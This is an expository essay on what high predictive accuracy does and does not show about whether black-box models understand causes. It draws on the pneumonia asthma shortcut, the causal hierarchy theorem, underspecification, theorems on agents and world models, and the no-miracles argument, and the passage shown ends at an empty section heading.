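# What High Accuracy Shows, and Does Not Show, About Whether a Black-Box Model Understands

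## Accuracy, opacity and what it would mean for a model to understand

A black-box model is a predictive model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. Machine learning, which fits models to data automatically, has produced many of them, including models that forecast deaths and storms, find tumours on scans and work out the shapes of proteins. They are usually judged by held-out accuracy, which is how well a model predicts cases that came from the same source as its training data but were kept out of training. A model with high held-out accuracy may have captured part of the mechanism, the process in the world that produces the outcome. Or it may rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the available data but is not what the developers meant the model to use, and that fails when conditions change. Telling these apart is hard, partly because people mean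 different things when they say that a model "understands".

### The pneumonia models

A medical project from the 1990s recurs throughout this literature. A group centred on the University of Pittsburgh wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home, where care costs far less. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. The researchers built eight models from 9,847 of these cases and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients died. Among the 30% of test patients that each model ranked most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died. Among the top 10%, about 435 people, at most two died for nearly every model.

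Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of the methods, which produced readable if-then rules, learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, they would have been in much more danger than the average patient. A hospital that used the model to choose whom to send home would have sent home people whose low death rate depended on being admitted.

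The group held back its most accurate models, neural networks, which pass inputs through layers of weighted sums, and went forward with logistic regression, which uses a single weighted sum. Nobody had seen the asthma rule inside a neural network. The researchers inferred that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the networks had too. They knew several ways to remove it, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned that no readable rule had exposed. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, gives some support to this worry. A newer, readable model trained on the pneumonia data also linked a history of chest pain or heart disease to lower risk, and according to the abstract, the 1990s network had probably learned the same thing without anyone noticing.

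There is less published evidence for the asthma story than its fame suggests. Cooper and colleagues did not report the asthma rule in 1997, and Caruana and colleagues give neither a death rate for asthmatic patients nor the number who went to intensive care. The pattern itself is not in much doubt, though, because Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a new model on the same 14,199 records.

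The rule was right as a forecast. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) calls what such a model estimates the risk "under current care", meaning the chance of death if doctors go on treating patients as they did when the data were collected. An insurer who wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die next year needs that number, so *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unedited model correct for actuarial use. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs a different number, the risk if the patient goes home. Once doctors act on the forecast, they also change the care it depended on.

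Cooper and colleagues saw the gap in 1997 and explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) complain that later writers overlooked this assumption and blamed machine learning for missing the context, when the problem was that people had used the model to answer a question it was not built for. They also object to Caruana and colleagues' proposal to delete the asthma term or redraw it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. The objection seems right. A hand-set weight may well be safer than the learned one, but it still does not estimate how asthmatic patients fare at home, and every other term still describes patients in hospital.

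### How accuracy is measured

Developers test on held-out cases because a model can score well on its training cases by fitting chance patterns in them. The simplest score is the share of held-out cases that the model classifies correctly. It is a poor guide when the outcome is rare, as counts from the Pittsburgh project show. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, trained sets of rules to sort patients into high and low risk. They could set how much more heavily the program penalized classifying a patient who died as low-risk than classifying a patient who lived as high-risk. The table gives their results on 4,352 held-out patients for two settings of this penalty.

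| Cost of a missed death, relative to a false alarm | Died, rated high risk | Died, rated low risk | Survived, rated high risk | Survived, rated low risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 29 | 422 | 18 | 3,883 |
| 30 to 1 | 436 | 15 | 2,395 | 1,506 |

With equal costs the rules are right about 29 + 3,883 = 3,912 patients, or 89.9%. But only 451 patients died, so a rule that called everybody low-risk would have been right about 3,901 of them, or 89.6%. The learned rules beat that empty rule by 11 patients. Sensitivity, the share of deaths that the model flags, is 29/451, or 6.4%. Specificity, the share of survivors whom it correctly rates low-risk, is 3,883/3,901, or 99.5%. (Ambrosino and colleagues treat "low risk" as the positive class, so in their own figures the two names change places.)

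In the lower row, accuracy drops to 44.6%, while sensitivity rises to 96.7% and specificity falls to 38.6%. This rule set is the useful one, even though it misclassifies more than half of the patients. Of the 1,521 patients it rates low-risk, 15 died, or about 1%, which is roughly the level the project's clinicians thought appropriate for clinical use.

Many models output a probability, and the user picks the threshold above which a patient counts as high-risk. Each threshold has its own sensitivity and specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against one minus specificity across all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. The AUC equals the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

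Caruana and colleagues quote an AUC of 0.86 for a neural network against 0.77 for logistic regression. These figures match those in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a different set of 2,287 patients, some of them treated at home, and predicted severe complications and emergency intensive care as well as death. The gap probably overstates the network's advantage. In the same study, logistic regression scored 0.829 when trained on 800 cases but 0.774 when trained on 1,601, and the readable rule-based model scored 0.851. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the neural network's lead over logistic regression was about 0.02.

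AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged but make the risks badly wrong. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match actual death rates, so about 10 in 100 patients assigned a 10% risk should die. Calibration is not enough by itself, because a model that assigned every patient the average death rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

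None of these measures could have revealed the asthma problem. The held-out patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and doctors there had also sent those with asthma to intensive care. Associating asthma with survival therefore improved a model's test score, and editing the model for safety would, if anything, have lowered that score slightly.

High accuracy also did not identify a single explanation of why patients die. The eight models of 1997 had error rates within one percentage point of each other, but the neural network used all 46 patient variables and about 600 weights, while another model used nine variables, ten parameters and no chest X-ray findings. The models often made mistakes on different patients. Statisticians use the term model multiplicity for cases where many models are equally accurate on the same data but work differently. At most one of these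 models can fully and correctly describe the mechanism, and the test scores do not show which one, if any, does.

### Kinds of opacity

A model is opaque when people cannot tell how it gets from input to output. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, identifies three sources of opacity. A company or a state may keep the workings secret, the person affected may lack the technical training to understand them, or the methods and scale of machine learning may make the model too complex for even an expert with full access to follow. Disclosure addresses secrecy and education addresses the lack of training, but neither does much about complexity.

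The pneumonia network was opaque because it was complex, though it was surprisingly small. Its builders had the code, the data and every weight, but still described what it had learned as difficult to inspect. The network had 600 parameters and the project's rule sets had between 192 and 1,040, so size alone does not explain the difficulty. A doctor can read one rule and judge it without looking at the others, but a single weight in a neural network has no meaning that a doctor could assess separately.

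Paul Humphreys, who introduced the term "epistemic opacity" in his work on computer simulation, defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all the parts of it that matter for knowing its result. It is essentially opaque if no one with that person's abilities could know them. The same model can therefore be opaque to a patient but clear to an engineer, or opaque now but clear in ten years. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), instead distinguishes between knowing the algorithm as a whole, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing what happened in a particular run with particular data on a particular machine. Her distinction fits neural networks well, since an engineer can log every multiplication behind a prediction without knowing what general procedure the trained network follows.

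Opacity and reliance on a shortcut are separate problems. The logistic regression in the pneumonia project had also learned the asthma pattern, which was visible as a negative weight. van Geloven and colleagues give a more recent example from PREDICT, a set of published equations for cardiovascular risk built on records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure medication, the equations give a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the risk to 8%, so a patient who read the equations as advice would stop taking the pills. The likely explanation is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even when neither affects the other. Here it is probably past high blood pressure, which leads doctors to prescribe the medication and also damages the heart and arteries. Transparency makes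 such a pattern easier to notice, but recognising it as misleading still takes someone who knows how doctors prescribe.

### What "the model understands" could mean

In the least demanding sense, which concerns behaviour, a model understands pneumonia if it keeps predicting well under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training. Evaluators can check this without examining the model's internals, for instance by external validation, which tests the model on data from a place, time or population not used in its development.

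A stricter sense of understanding requires a causal model, which represents what affects what and can be used to work out the result of changing something. A system that understood pneumonia in this way would give a much higher risk for an asthmatic patient at home than for the same patient in intensive care.

For others, understanding means that the model holds an accurate representation of its subject or, more specifically, a world model. A world model is an internal representation of the state and rules of the thing being predicted, which the model uses to make its predictions. Some reserve the word for grasping reasons as a person does. A good physician who read the asthma rule would see why it held, see that the reason no longer applies once the patient goes home, and be able to defend that judgement to a colleague. Whether anything other than a person could do this is a question about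 minds as much as about models.

A model can meet one of these senses of understanding without meeting the others. The asthma rule would still predict well in a new city whose hospitals also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, so a model could pass external validation there without a causal model. Conversely, a correct causal model of the disease could fail in a new hospital because of differences in how data are coded, for example. Lasko and colleagues note that institutions may use different codes for clinically equivalent laboratory tests. A network might also represent a hospital's admission policy quite accurately without representing it as something that doctors could change.

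The word "shortcut" is similarly imprecise. Lasko and colleagues point out that a radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, which is information about the hospital's routine rather than the patient's lungs. They see no reason why a model should not use it too. Whether a feature counts as a shortcut therefore depends on what the developers wanted the model for, and a judgment about a model's understanding should probably specify that use too.

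Whether a model understands is a separate question from whether people come to understand anything by using it. Philosophers disagree about the second question when the model is opaque. The Pittsburgh researchers learned something true about hospital care from a rule that contained no causal knowledge. A model could also represent a disease very well in a form that teaches its users nothing.

### Prediction, explanation and three levels of causal question

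Some of the confusion comes from two aims of modelling that statisticians have long distinguished. Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) described one group of statisticians who assume that a particular process generated the data and estimate its parameters, and another who treat the process as unknown and look only for a function that predicts well. Breiman thought statisticians relied far too heavily on the first approach, and he defended predictive accuracy on held-out data as the better test of a model.

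Galit Shmueli, in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), showed why the aims can conflict. The expected squared error of a prediction is the sum of three parts:

expected error = noise in the outcome + bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's predictions are off on average because its form is wrong. Variance is how much its predictions would change if someone trained it on a different sample. A researcher who wants to explain tries to reduce bias, since the aim is to find the true form. A researcher who wants to predict only needs the sum of the two to be small, and may accept a form known to be false if it reduces variance more than it increases bias. With noisy data or a small sample, a simplified false model can predict better than the true one, so better prediction is not by itself evidence of a truer model, even if the world stays the same.

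A hospital's question is different again, because it concerns an action. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to found the modern mathematics of causation, sorts such questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining how things could have been different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of every 100 asthmatic pneumonia patients die under the usual intensive care, and that 25 would die if doctors sent all 100 home.

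Seeing means asking which things occur together, for example how likely a patient with asthma is to die. The answer is 5%, and any model that predicts well under current care will give a probability close to that.

Doing means asking about an intervention, in which someone sets a variable to a value rather than only observing that it has that value. Pearl writes this with a "do" operator. The probability of death given asthma and do(send home) is 25%, but researchers can't get that figure by counting the hospital's past patients if all of them went to intensive care. A randomised trial would supply it, but Cooper and colleagues ruled one out in 1997 as unethical, because it would have sent some severely ill people home at random. Without a trial, researchers need assumptions about what causes what. Cooper and colleagues mention this briefly when they describe a method that searches for causal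 diagrams and returns a set that fit the data equally well. They say that the choice of diagram makes no difference for predicting who dies, but they expressly exclude predictions about the effects of treatment from that claim.

Imagining otherwise concerns what would have happened to a particular person, such as whether a patient who survived intensive care would have died at home. Even a perfect trial would not settle this. Suppose 5 of every 100 patients die in the intensive care arm and 25 of every 100 die in the home arm. If the 5 who die in intensive care would all have died at home too, intensive care saved 20 of the 95 survivors. If those 5 would all have lived at home, it saved 25. The trial's death rates are the same in both cases. Mathematicians have proved that, in general, data from one level do not determine the answers at the level above.

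## What mathematics says predictions can reveal about causes

The gap between seeing and doing appears even with two variables. Suppose X and Y each take the values 0 and 1 equally often and agree in 90% of cases. Then 45% of cases have both at 1, another 45% have both at 0, and each of the two possible mismatches occurs in 5%. At least three mechanisms produce exactly these frequencies. X may cause Y, with a fair coin setting X and Y copying X nine times out of ten. Y may cause X in the same way. Or X and Y may have no effect on each other but share a hidden cause Z, a fair coin that X always copies and Y copies nine times out of ten.

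| Mechanism | Chance that Y = 1 after observing X = 1 | Chance that Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Z causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rule "predict that Y equals X" has a held-out accuracy of 90% under all three mechanisms, and no other rule based on X does better. More test cases would make the accuracy estimate more precise, but they would not favour any mechanism, because all three generate the same frequencies.

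If X may affect Y and hidden causes may affect both, the observations show only that the chance that Y = 1 after someone sets X to 1 is between 0.45 and 0.95. In half of all cases X is already 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing, and these cases contribute 0.45 to that chance. In the other half, nobody has observed what Y would be if X were 1, so these cases could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5. More observations of the same kind would not narrow the range.

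### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that the example is typical. Roughly, knowing everything about which things occur together is almost never enough to answer every question about what an action would do. Similarly, knowing everything about what actions do is almost never enough to answer every question about what would have happened to particular individuals.

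The exact statement uses structural causal models. Such a model has background variables, set by factors outside the model, a probability distribution over them, and internal variables, each computed by a function of background variables and other internal variables. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant. A fully specified model therefore fixes the answers at all three of Pearl's levels. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one for a model if every model with the same lower-level probabilities also has the same higher-level probabilities. The theorem, which *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates formally, is that the set of models for which any such collapse occurs has measure zero.

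"Almost never" here means on a set of measure zero. A single point on a line has zero length, so a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting it, although the point exists. The phrase refers to the space of possible mechanisms, not the share of datasets or patients, and it does not assume that nature picks mechanisms at random. For the step from seeing to doing, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves a stronger result, that without assumptions the observed probabilities never determine all the results of interventions.

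The theorem rules out any general method for answering every causal question correctly from observational data alone. A larger network or a better training algorithm does not help, because the theorem holds even when the observed probabilities are known exactly. Observational data might still settle some causal questions, since the theorem shows only that they cannot settle all of them. A network trained on observations may also have the right causal model, through luck or good design, but its held-out accuracy is no evidence that it does.

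Bareinboim and colleagues give a made-up medical case in which a drug appears to raise survival but lowers it. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not. If doctors gave the drug to everybody, 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. A quarter of the population has natural resistance to the disease, and nearly all of these people have high blood pressure, which leads doctors to prescribe the drug. Most treated patients therefore have the resistance and would probably have survived anyway.

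Somebody who knew the causal diagram could get the right answer from the same records. In this example blood pressure is the only route by which resistance influences who gets the drug, so comparing patients with the same blood pressure removes the confounding. All treated patients with high blood pressure survive, and so do 1.6% of treated patients without it. High blood pressure occurs in 23.75% of the population. The survival rate if everybody took the drug is therefore

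0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25,

which matches the true figure. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.40. The diagram does the work here. If the drug raised blood pressure, and not the other way round, the same arithmetic on the same records would generally give a wrong answer, and nothing in the records need show it.

An experiment is the other way to restore the inference. In the example with X and Y, setting X at random shows whether X affects Y, and setting Y at random distinguishes the remaining two mechanisms. Sometimes a weaker assumption is enough. If X always happens before Y, then Y cannot cause X, although a hidden common cause is still possible. Assumptions about the mathematical form of the mechanism can sometimes identify the direction of an effect too.

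Statisticians who prefer other formal languages for causation accept the basic point. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, note that learning about interventions takes assumptions beyond those needed to study association. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, criticize structural causal models as a poor fit for much everyday causal reasoning, and want researchers to focus less on guarantees and more on models good enough to act on. They still hold that scale alone cannot remove confounding and that doing so takes either expert knowledge or a different kind of data. Their criticism affects how much the word "every" in the theorem should matter, because a hospital rarely needs every causal answer and may need only an approximate answer to one question.

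### Many models with one score

One set of data can fit several mechanisms, and in machine learning one training procedure can also produce many models. Leo Breiman, in the 2001 essay on the two cultures of statistics, called this multiplicity of models the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. With 30 candidate variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a regression, and Breiman observed that many of these equations usually fit within 1% of the best one. These equations differ on which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

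Multiplicity would matter less if the models also behaved alike in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training. They compared the copies on stress tests, which are designed so that a model relying on a suspected shortcut would probably fail.

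Their clearest figures come from 50 copies of a common image classifier. On ordinary held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The drop in accuracy is a familiar effect of distribution shift, but the wider spread is evidence of underspecification because it shows that models with nearly the same held-out accuracy differed in how well they classified pixelated photographs.

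D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in medical networks. When they retrained a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, the copies differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Copies of a network for skin conditions differed in how well they did on particular skin types. A third set of networks predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers changed the recorded time of day and the mix of laboratory tests, which reflect a ward's routine more than the state of a patient's kidneys. Networks with different seeds changed their decisions about different patients.

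A textbook epidemic model, which D'Amour and colleagues also use as an illustration, shows how much two models that fit the same data can disagree. Early in an outbreak nearly everybody is susceptible, so the number of infected people grows at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each infected person infects 0.2 others a day and stays infectious for 10 days, a recovery rate of 0.1. Infections then grow by about 10% a day. They grow equally fast if each person infects 0.5 others a day but stays infectious for only 2.5 days, a recovery rate of 0.4. Both versions fit the early counts, and both would fit a test set drawn from the same weeks. But at the peak, about 15% of the population would be infected at once in the first version and about 2% in the second. They disagree even though both have the right kind of mechanism, because the early data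 don't determine its parameters.

These experiments show that many models can have the same held-out score but behave differently under new conditions. A developer who uses that score to pick one of them has in effect chosen its behaviour under new conditions at random. The experiments do not show that every copy of a network relies on a shortcut, or that the differences are always large enough to matter.

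A well-known study supports a similar point about COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid checked COMPAS against the records of about 7,200 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its predictions about the next two years were right for 65.4% of those defendants. A simple linear classifier given only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was right for 66.8% of held-out defendants. Predicting no new offence for anybody would have been right about 55% of the time.

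Dressel and Farid pointed out that COMPAS draws on up to 137 pieces of information, but the company behind it replied that the score in question uses only six. The argument holds for either number. Predictions based only on age and a count of convictions match COMPAS's accuracy of about 65%. Nobody would claim that those two facts describe why people offend, so that accuracy cannot show that COMPAS has captured anything deeper. But the match does not show that COMPAS uses the same two facts.

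### When success does require a causal model

The results so far limit what accuracy under one set of conditions can show. Other theorems derive what a system must have learned if it succeeds under many conditions. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision, which can be a prediction, and gets a score for it. The agent's regret is the gap between its expected score and the best achievable one. Someone then changes the environment by intervening on one or more of its variables and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must do well straight away, without retraining.

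Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent's regret is zero for every mixture of such interventions, its decisions determine the true causal model, both the diagram and the probabilities, of all the variables that affect its score, even those it never observes. If the regret is small but not zero, the decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret decisions under these interventions.

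The example with X and Y shows how the proof works. An agent guesses Y without seeing X and scores one point if it is right. The experimenter announces that somebody will set X to 1 with probability q, and will otherwise set Y to 0. If p is the unknown chance that Y = 1 after someone sets X to 1, then the chance that Y = 1 is q × p, and the best guess switches from 0 to 1 when q × p passes one half. If X causes Y, then p is 0.9 and an optimal agent switches at q = 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If X does not affect Y, then p is 0.5, and guessing 1 never becomes the better choice. The experimenter can therefore calculate p by raising q gradually and watching for the switch. Richens and Everitt's procedure repeats this with other mixtures until it has the whole model. An agent with some regret may switch slightly too early or too late, which causes the errors in the recovered model.

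The result depends on several assumptions. The agent has to cope with interventions on all the variables in the environment, far more than any test has covered. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, since otherwise the agent could always give the same answer without knowing anything about the environment. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. It fails, for instance, where a variable affects the spread of an outcome but not its average, and so never changes the best decision.

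The remaining assumption is that the agent's decision does not affect the outcome used to score it. In the pneumonia case, this holds for a model that only predicts who will die, but not for one that decides whom to admit, because admission changes who dies. Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption was only a convenience. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the outcome.

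Richens and Everitt illustrate the theorem with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a particular treatment. To assess their risks well from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. The example is persuasive partly because the doctor knows about the treatment, whereas a deployed model often isn't told what has changed. Knowing about the change makes the task easier, so an agent that succeeds without being told must have learned at least as much as one that is told. But an outsider can recover the causal model from the agent only by testing it on many changes that are described to it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* removes the explicit label for the task or environment and locates the necessary information in the agent's memory of its observations.

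### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and each action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent always sees the current state. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. The agent's failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.25, this agent must achieve it with probability at least 0.6.

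The proof turns each unknown probability into a bet. Suppose the question is how often a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state, and the true probability is p = 0.9. The experimenter offers the agent a choice of two goals, which it makes with its first move. One is to try the action 100 times and reach the next state at most k times, and the other is to reach it more than k times. When k is small, an optimal agent picks "more than k". As k rises it eventually switches, and here it does so at k = 90. Dividing by 100 recovers p. Richens and colleagues prove that for an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, the error of such an estimate is at most

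√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.9 and n = 101, the bound is 0.042 for a perfect agent and 0.06 for one with a failure rate of 0.5. So an agent that often fails at long tasks must still have learned a good deal about its environment. For a rare event with p = 0.001, however, the bound for a perfect agent is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. An agent could meet the standard and still be badly wrong about such an event in relative terms.

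The result depends on the depth of the goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to reach the right state on its next move, even perfect performance reveals nothing definite about the probabilities. In their test with 20 states and 5 actions, the worst-case assumption was stricter than necessary. Although the agents failed completely at some goals, the average error of the recovered model still shrank at about the rate in the formula as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

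The proof shows that an outsider could calculate the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. This is weaker than showing that the agent uses an internal world model, and Richens and colleagues say they prove nothing about whether it plans with one. The agent also doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, because it can reach any goal in a fixed world by knowing how the whole state changes after each action. It would need the direction of causation only if somebody intervened on one of the variables. Coping with changed environments therefore takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one.

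Several papers from 2026 relax the assumptions, which shows how the proof works. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments they cannot fully see, provided that the failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes discusses an odd consequence of this extension. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent that saw nothing useful could achieve them by moving at random after its first choice. It would only need to know which of the two options is likelier. If the goals referred to what the agent observes rather than the true state, it could be optimal without knowing the hidden world at all.

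Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case requirement with low average regret over a specified set of tasks. The result recovers the effects of the agent's actions, as long as choosing an action is an intervention. It does not in general recover answers to counterfactual questions, Pearl's third level, even if the agent is perfect. Nayebi also states that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test.

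Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no realistic agent can meet the requirement of success on all goals. They prove that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal must fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. This result covers only such memoryless agents, so it is narrower than their slogan that general agents are not universal. They propose instead to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals that depend only on that transition. For a transition probability of p = 0.9, a depth of 20 and a failure rate of 0.05, their bound on the error is about 0.03. However, the published algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks the agent against it, so it can confirm that an agent knows something the evaluator already knows, but it can't discover an unknown mechanism.

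### The range of conditions tested

The negative and positive theorems are compatible because they start from different evidence. The causal hierarchy theorem concerns data gathered without intervention. Richens and Everitt assume good decisions under every intervention of a certain kind, and they note that such decisions already carry information from Pearl's second level. In the example with X and Y, the rule "predict that Y equals X" is right 90% of the time under all three mechanisms when nobody intervenes. If somebody sets X by coin toss, the rule stays 90% accurate where X causes Y but falls to 50% under the other two mechanisms.

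The number of test sites is a poor measure of how much a test reveals about causes. Ten more hospitals that all send asthmatic pneumonia patients to intensive care would add many patients but little information about the effect of intensive care. One hospital that treated some of these patients on an ordinary ward could add a great deal, as long as its doctors had not chosen the mildest cases for that ward.

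Real evaluations fall between the two extremes. Richens and Everitt expect that success over a smaller set of changes still implies some causal knowledge, though less of it, but they don't prove how much. The theorems also assume that the agent would succeed under every change in a very large set, and an evaluator can try only some of them. To conclude that a model has learned the mechanism, the evaluator must first infer from those results that it would succeed under the remaining changes, and the theorems don't justify that inference.

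## Philosophical arguments from predictive success

Philosophers of science have long debated whether a theory's success in some tests is a reason to think it true. Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that if the theories of physics and chemistry were not at least roughly true, their success at prediction would be a miracle. This no-miracles argument is the best known in the debate and a central argument for scientific realism, the view that successful theories describe the world approximately as it is, including parts that nobody can observe directly. Anti-realists hold that success justifies trusting a theory's predictions but not believing its account of unobservable things.

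### The base-rate objection and its repair

In its simple form the argument has two premises: a roughly true theory would probably succeed, and a false one probably would not. Colin Howson, and later P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender, objected that these premises do not support the conclusion, because they leave out how common true theories are. Bayes' theorem shows what is missing. With A for "the theory is accurate" and S for "the theory succeeds", it reads

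P(A given S) = P(S given A) × P(A) / [P(S given A) × P(A) + P(S given not A) × P(not A)].

Suppose accurate theories succeed 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 10%. If half of all theories are accurate, then 90% of successful theories are accurate. But if only 10 theories in 1,000 are accurate, 9 of those succeed along with 99 of the 990 inaccurate ones, so only 9 of the 108 successful theories, or about 8%, are accurate. A realist can't assume that accurate theories are common, because that is much of what the anti-realist denies.

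Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed a repair in *The No Miracles Argument Without the Base Rate Fallacy* (2018). Nobody can count the true theories in a field directly, but scientists can count the successful ones. If accurate theories succeed at rate h and inaccurate ones at rate l, the overall success rate s is a mixture of the two:

s = h × P(A) + l × (1 − P(A)), and therefore P(A) = (s − l) / (h − l).

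Let h be 0.9 and l be 0.1 again, and suppose that 30% of all candidate theories succeed. The share of accurate theories is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, and the probability that a successful theory is accurate is 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.75. The argument can therefore work even in a field where most theories fail.

### From theories to AI models

This numerical example comes from Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, who extended the argument to AI in *Does the No Miracles Argument Apply to AI?* (2024). They hold that anyone who accepts the frequency-based argument for scientific theories should also accept it for AI systems that predict successfully, but they do not claim that either argument is sound. They point out that an anti-realist could instead argue that the conclusion about AI is absurd, so the original argument must be faulty.

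Rowbottom and colleagues had to address several differences between theories and networks to draw a parallel between them. A theory consists of statements that can be true or false, whereas a network consists of numbers, so they replace truth with accuracy, which also applies to things like maps. Some philosophers say nothing represents anything unless a person intends it to. Rowbottom and colleagues answer that leading accounts of how brains represent the world don't require such intentions, and that a network could meet the same conditions.

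It is also hard to find anything in a network that corresponds to a single theory, but scientists rarely predict from a single theory either. When Urbain Le Verrier worked out in 1846 where an unseen planet must be, he combined Newton's laws with estimated masses, approximations and the Titius-Bode law, a numerical rule for planetary spacing that is not even roughly true in general. Astronomers still found the planet, Neptune. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that predictive success supports the accuracy of the whole apparatus, not of each part, and they apply the same standard to AI.

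Rowbottom and colleagues' main case is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In the 2020 CASP14 competition, which compared predictions with structures determined in laboratories, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), against 2.8 for the runner-up. The system draws on known structures and the sequences of evolutionarily related proteins. One component, the Evoformer, turns this information into a provisional description of which parts of the chain lie close together, and another calculates the atoms' positions and repeatedly refines them. Rowbottom and colleagues argue, without estimating the probabilities, that a system that systematically misrepresented protein structure, for instance by violating geometrical constraints, would be much less likely to predict so well.

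The argument is persuasive about the finished shapes but much less so about folding, the physical process by which a chain reaches its shape. A network could represent which parts of a folded protein touch, and how such contacts leave traces in related sequences, without representing the forces involved or the order in which the folds form. The argument concludes that a successful system accurately represents the target of its task, so what it shows about a system depends on the task. The pneumonia models' task was to predict who dies under current care. Their success is some evidence that they represented that risk accurately, but hardly any evidence that they represented the effect of intensive care.

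An anti-realist might say that no such explanation is needed. Bas van Fraassen argued that successful theories are no surprise because scientists discard the others. Developers likewise adjust a network until it predicts well. Rowbottom and colleagues borrow Jarrett Leplin's reply that strict qualifying rounds explain why Wimbledon finalists are all good players, but not what makes any one of them good. Similarly, training explains how developers obtained a successful network, but not why the finished network succeeds. The reply is fair, but the selection method still matters to the argument because it affects how often inaccurate models pass.

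### When shortcuts succeed too

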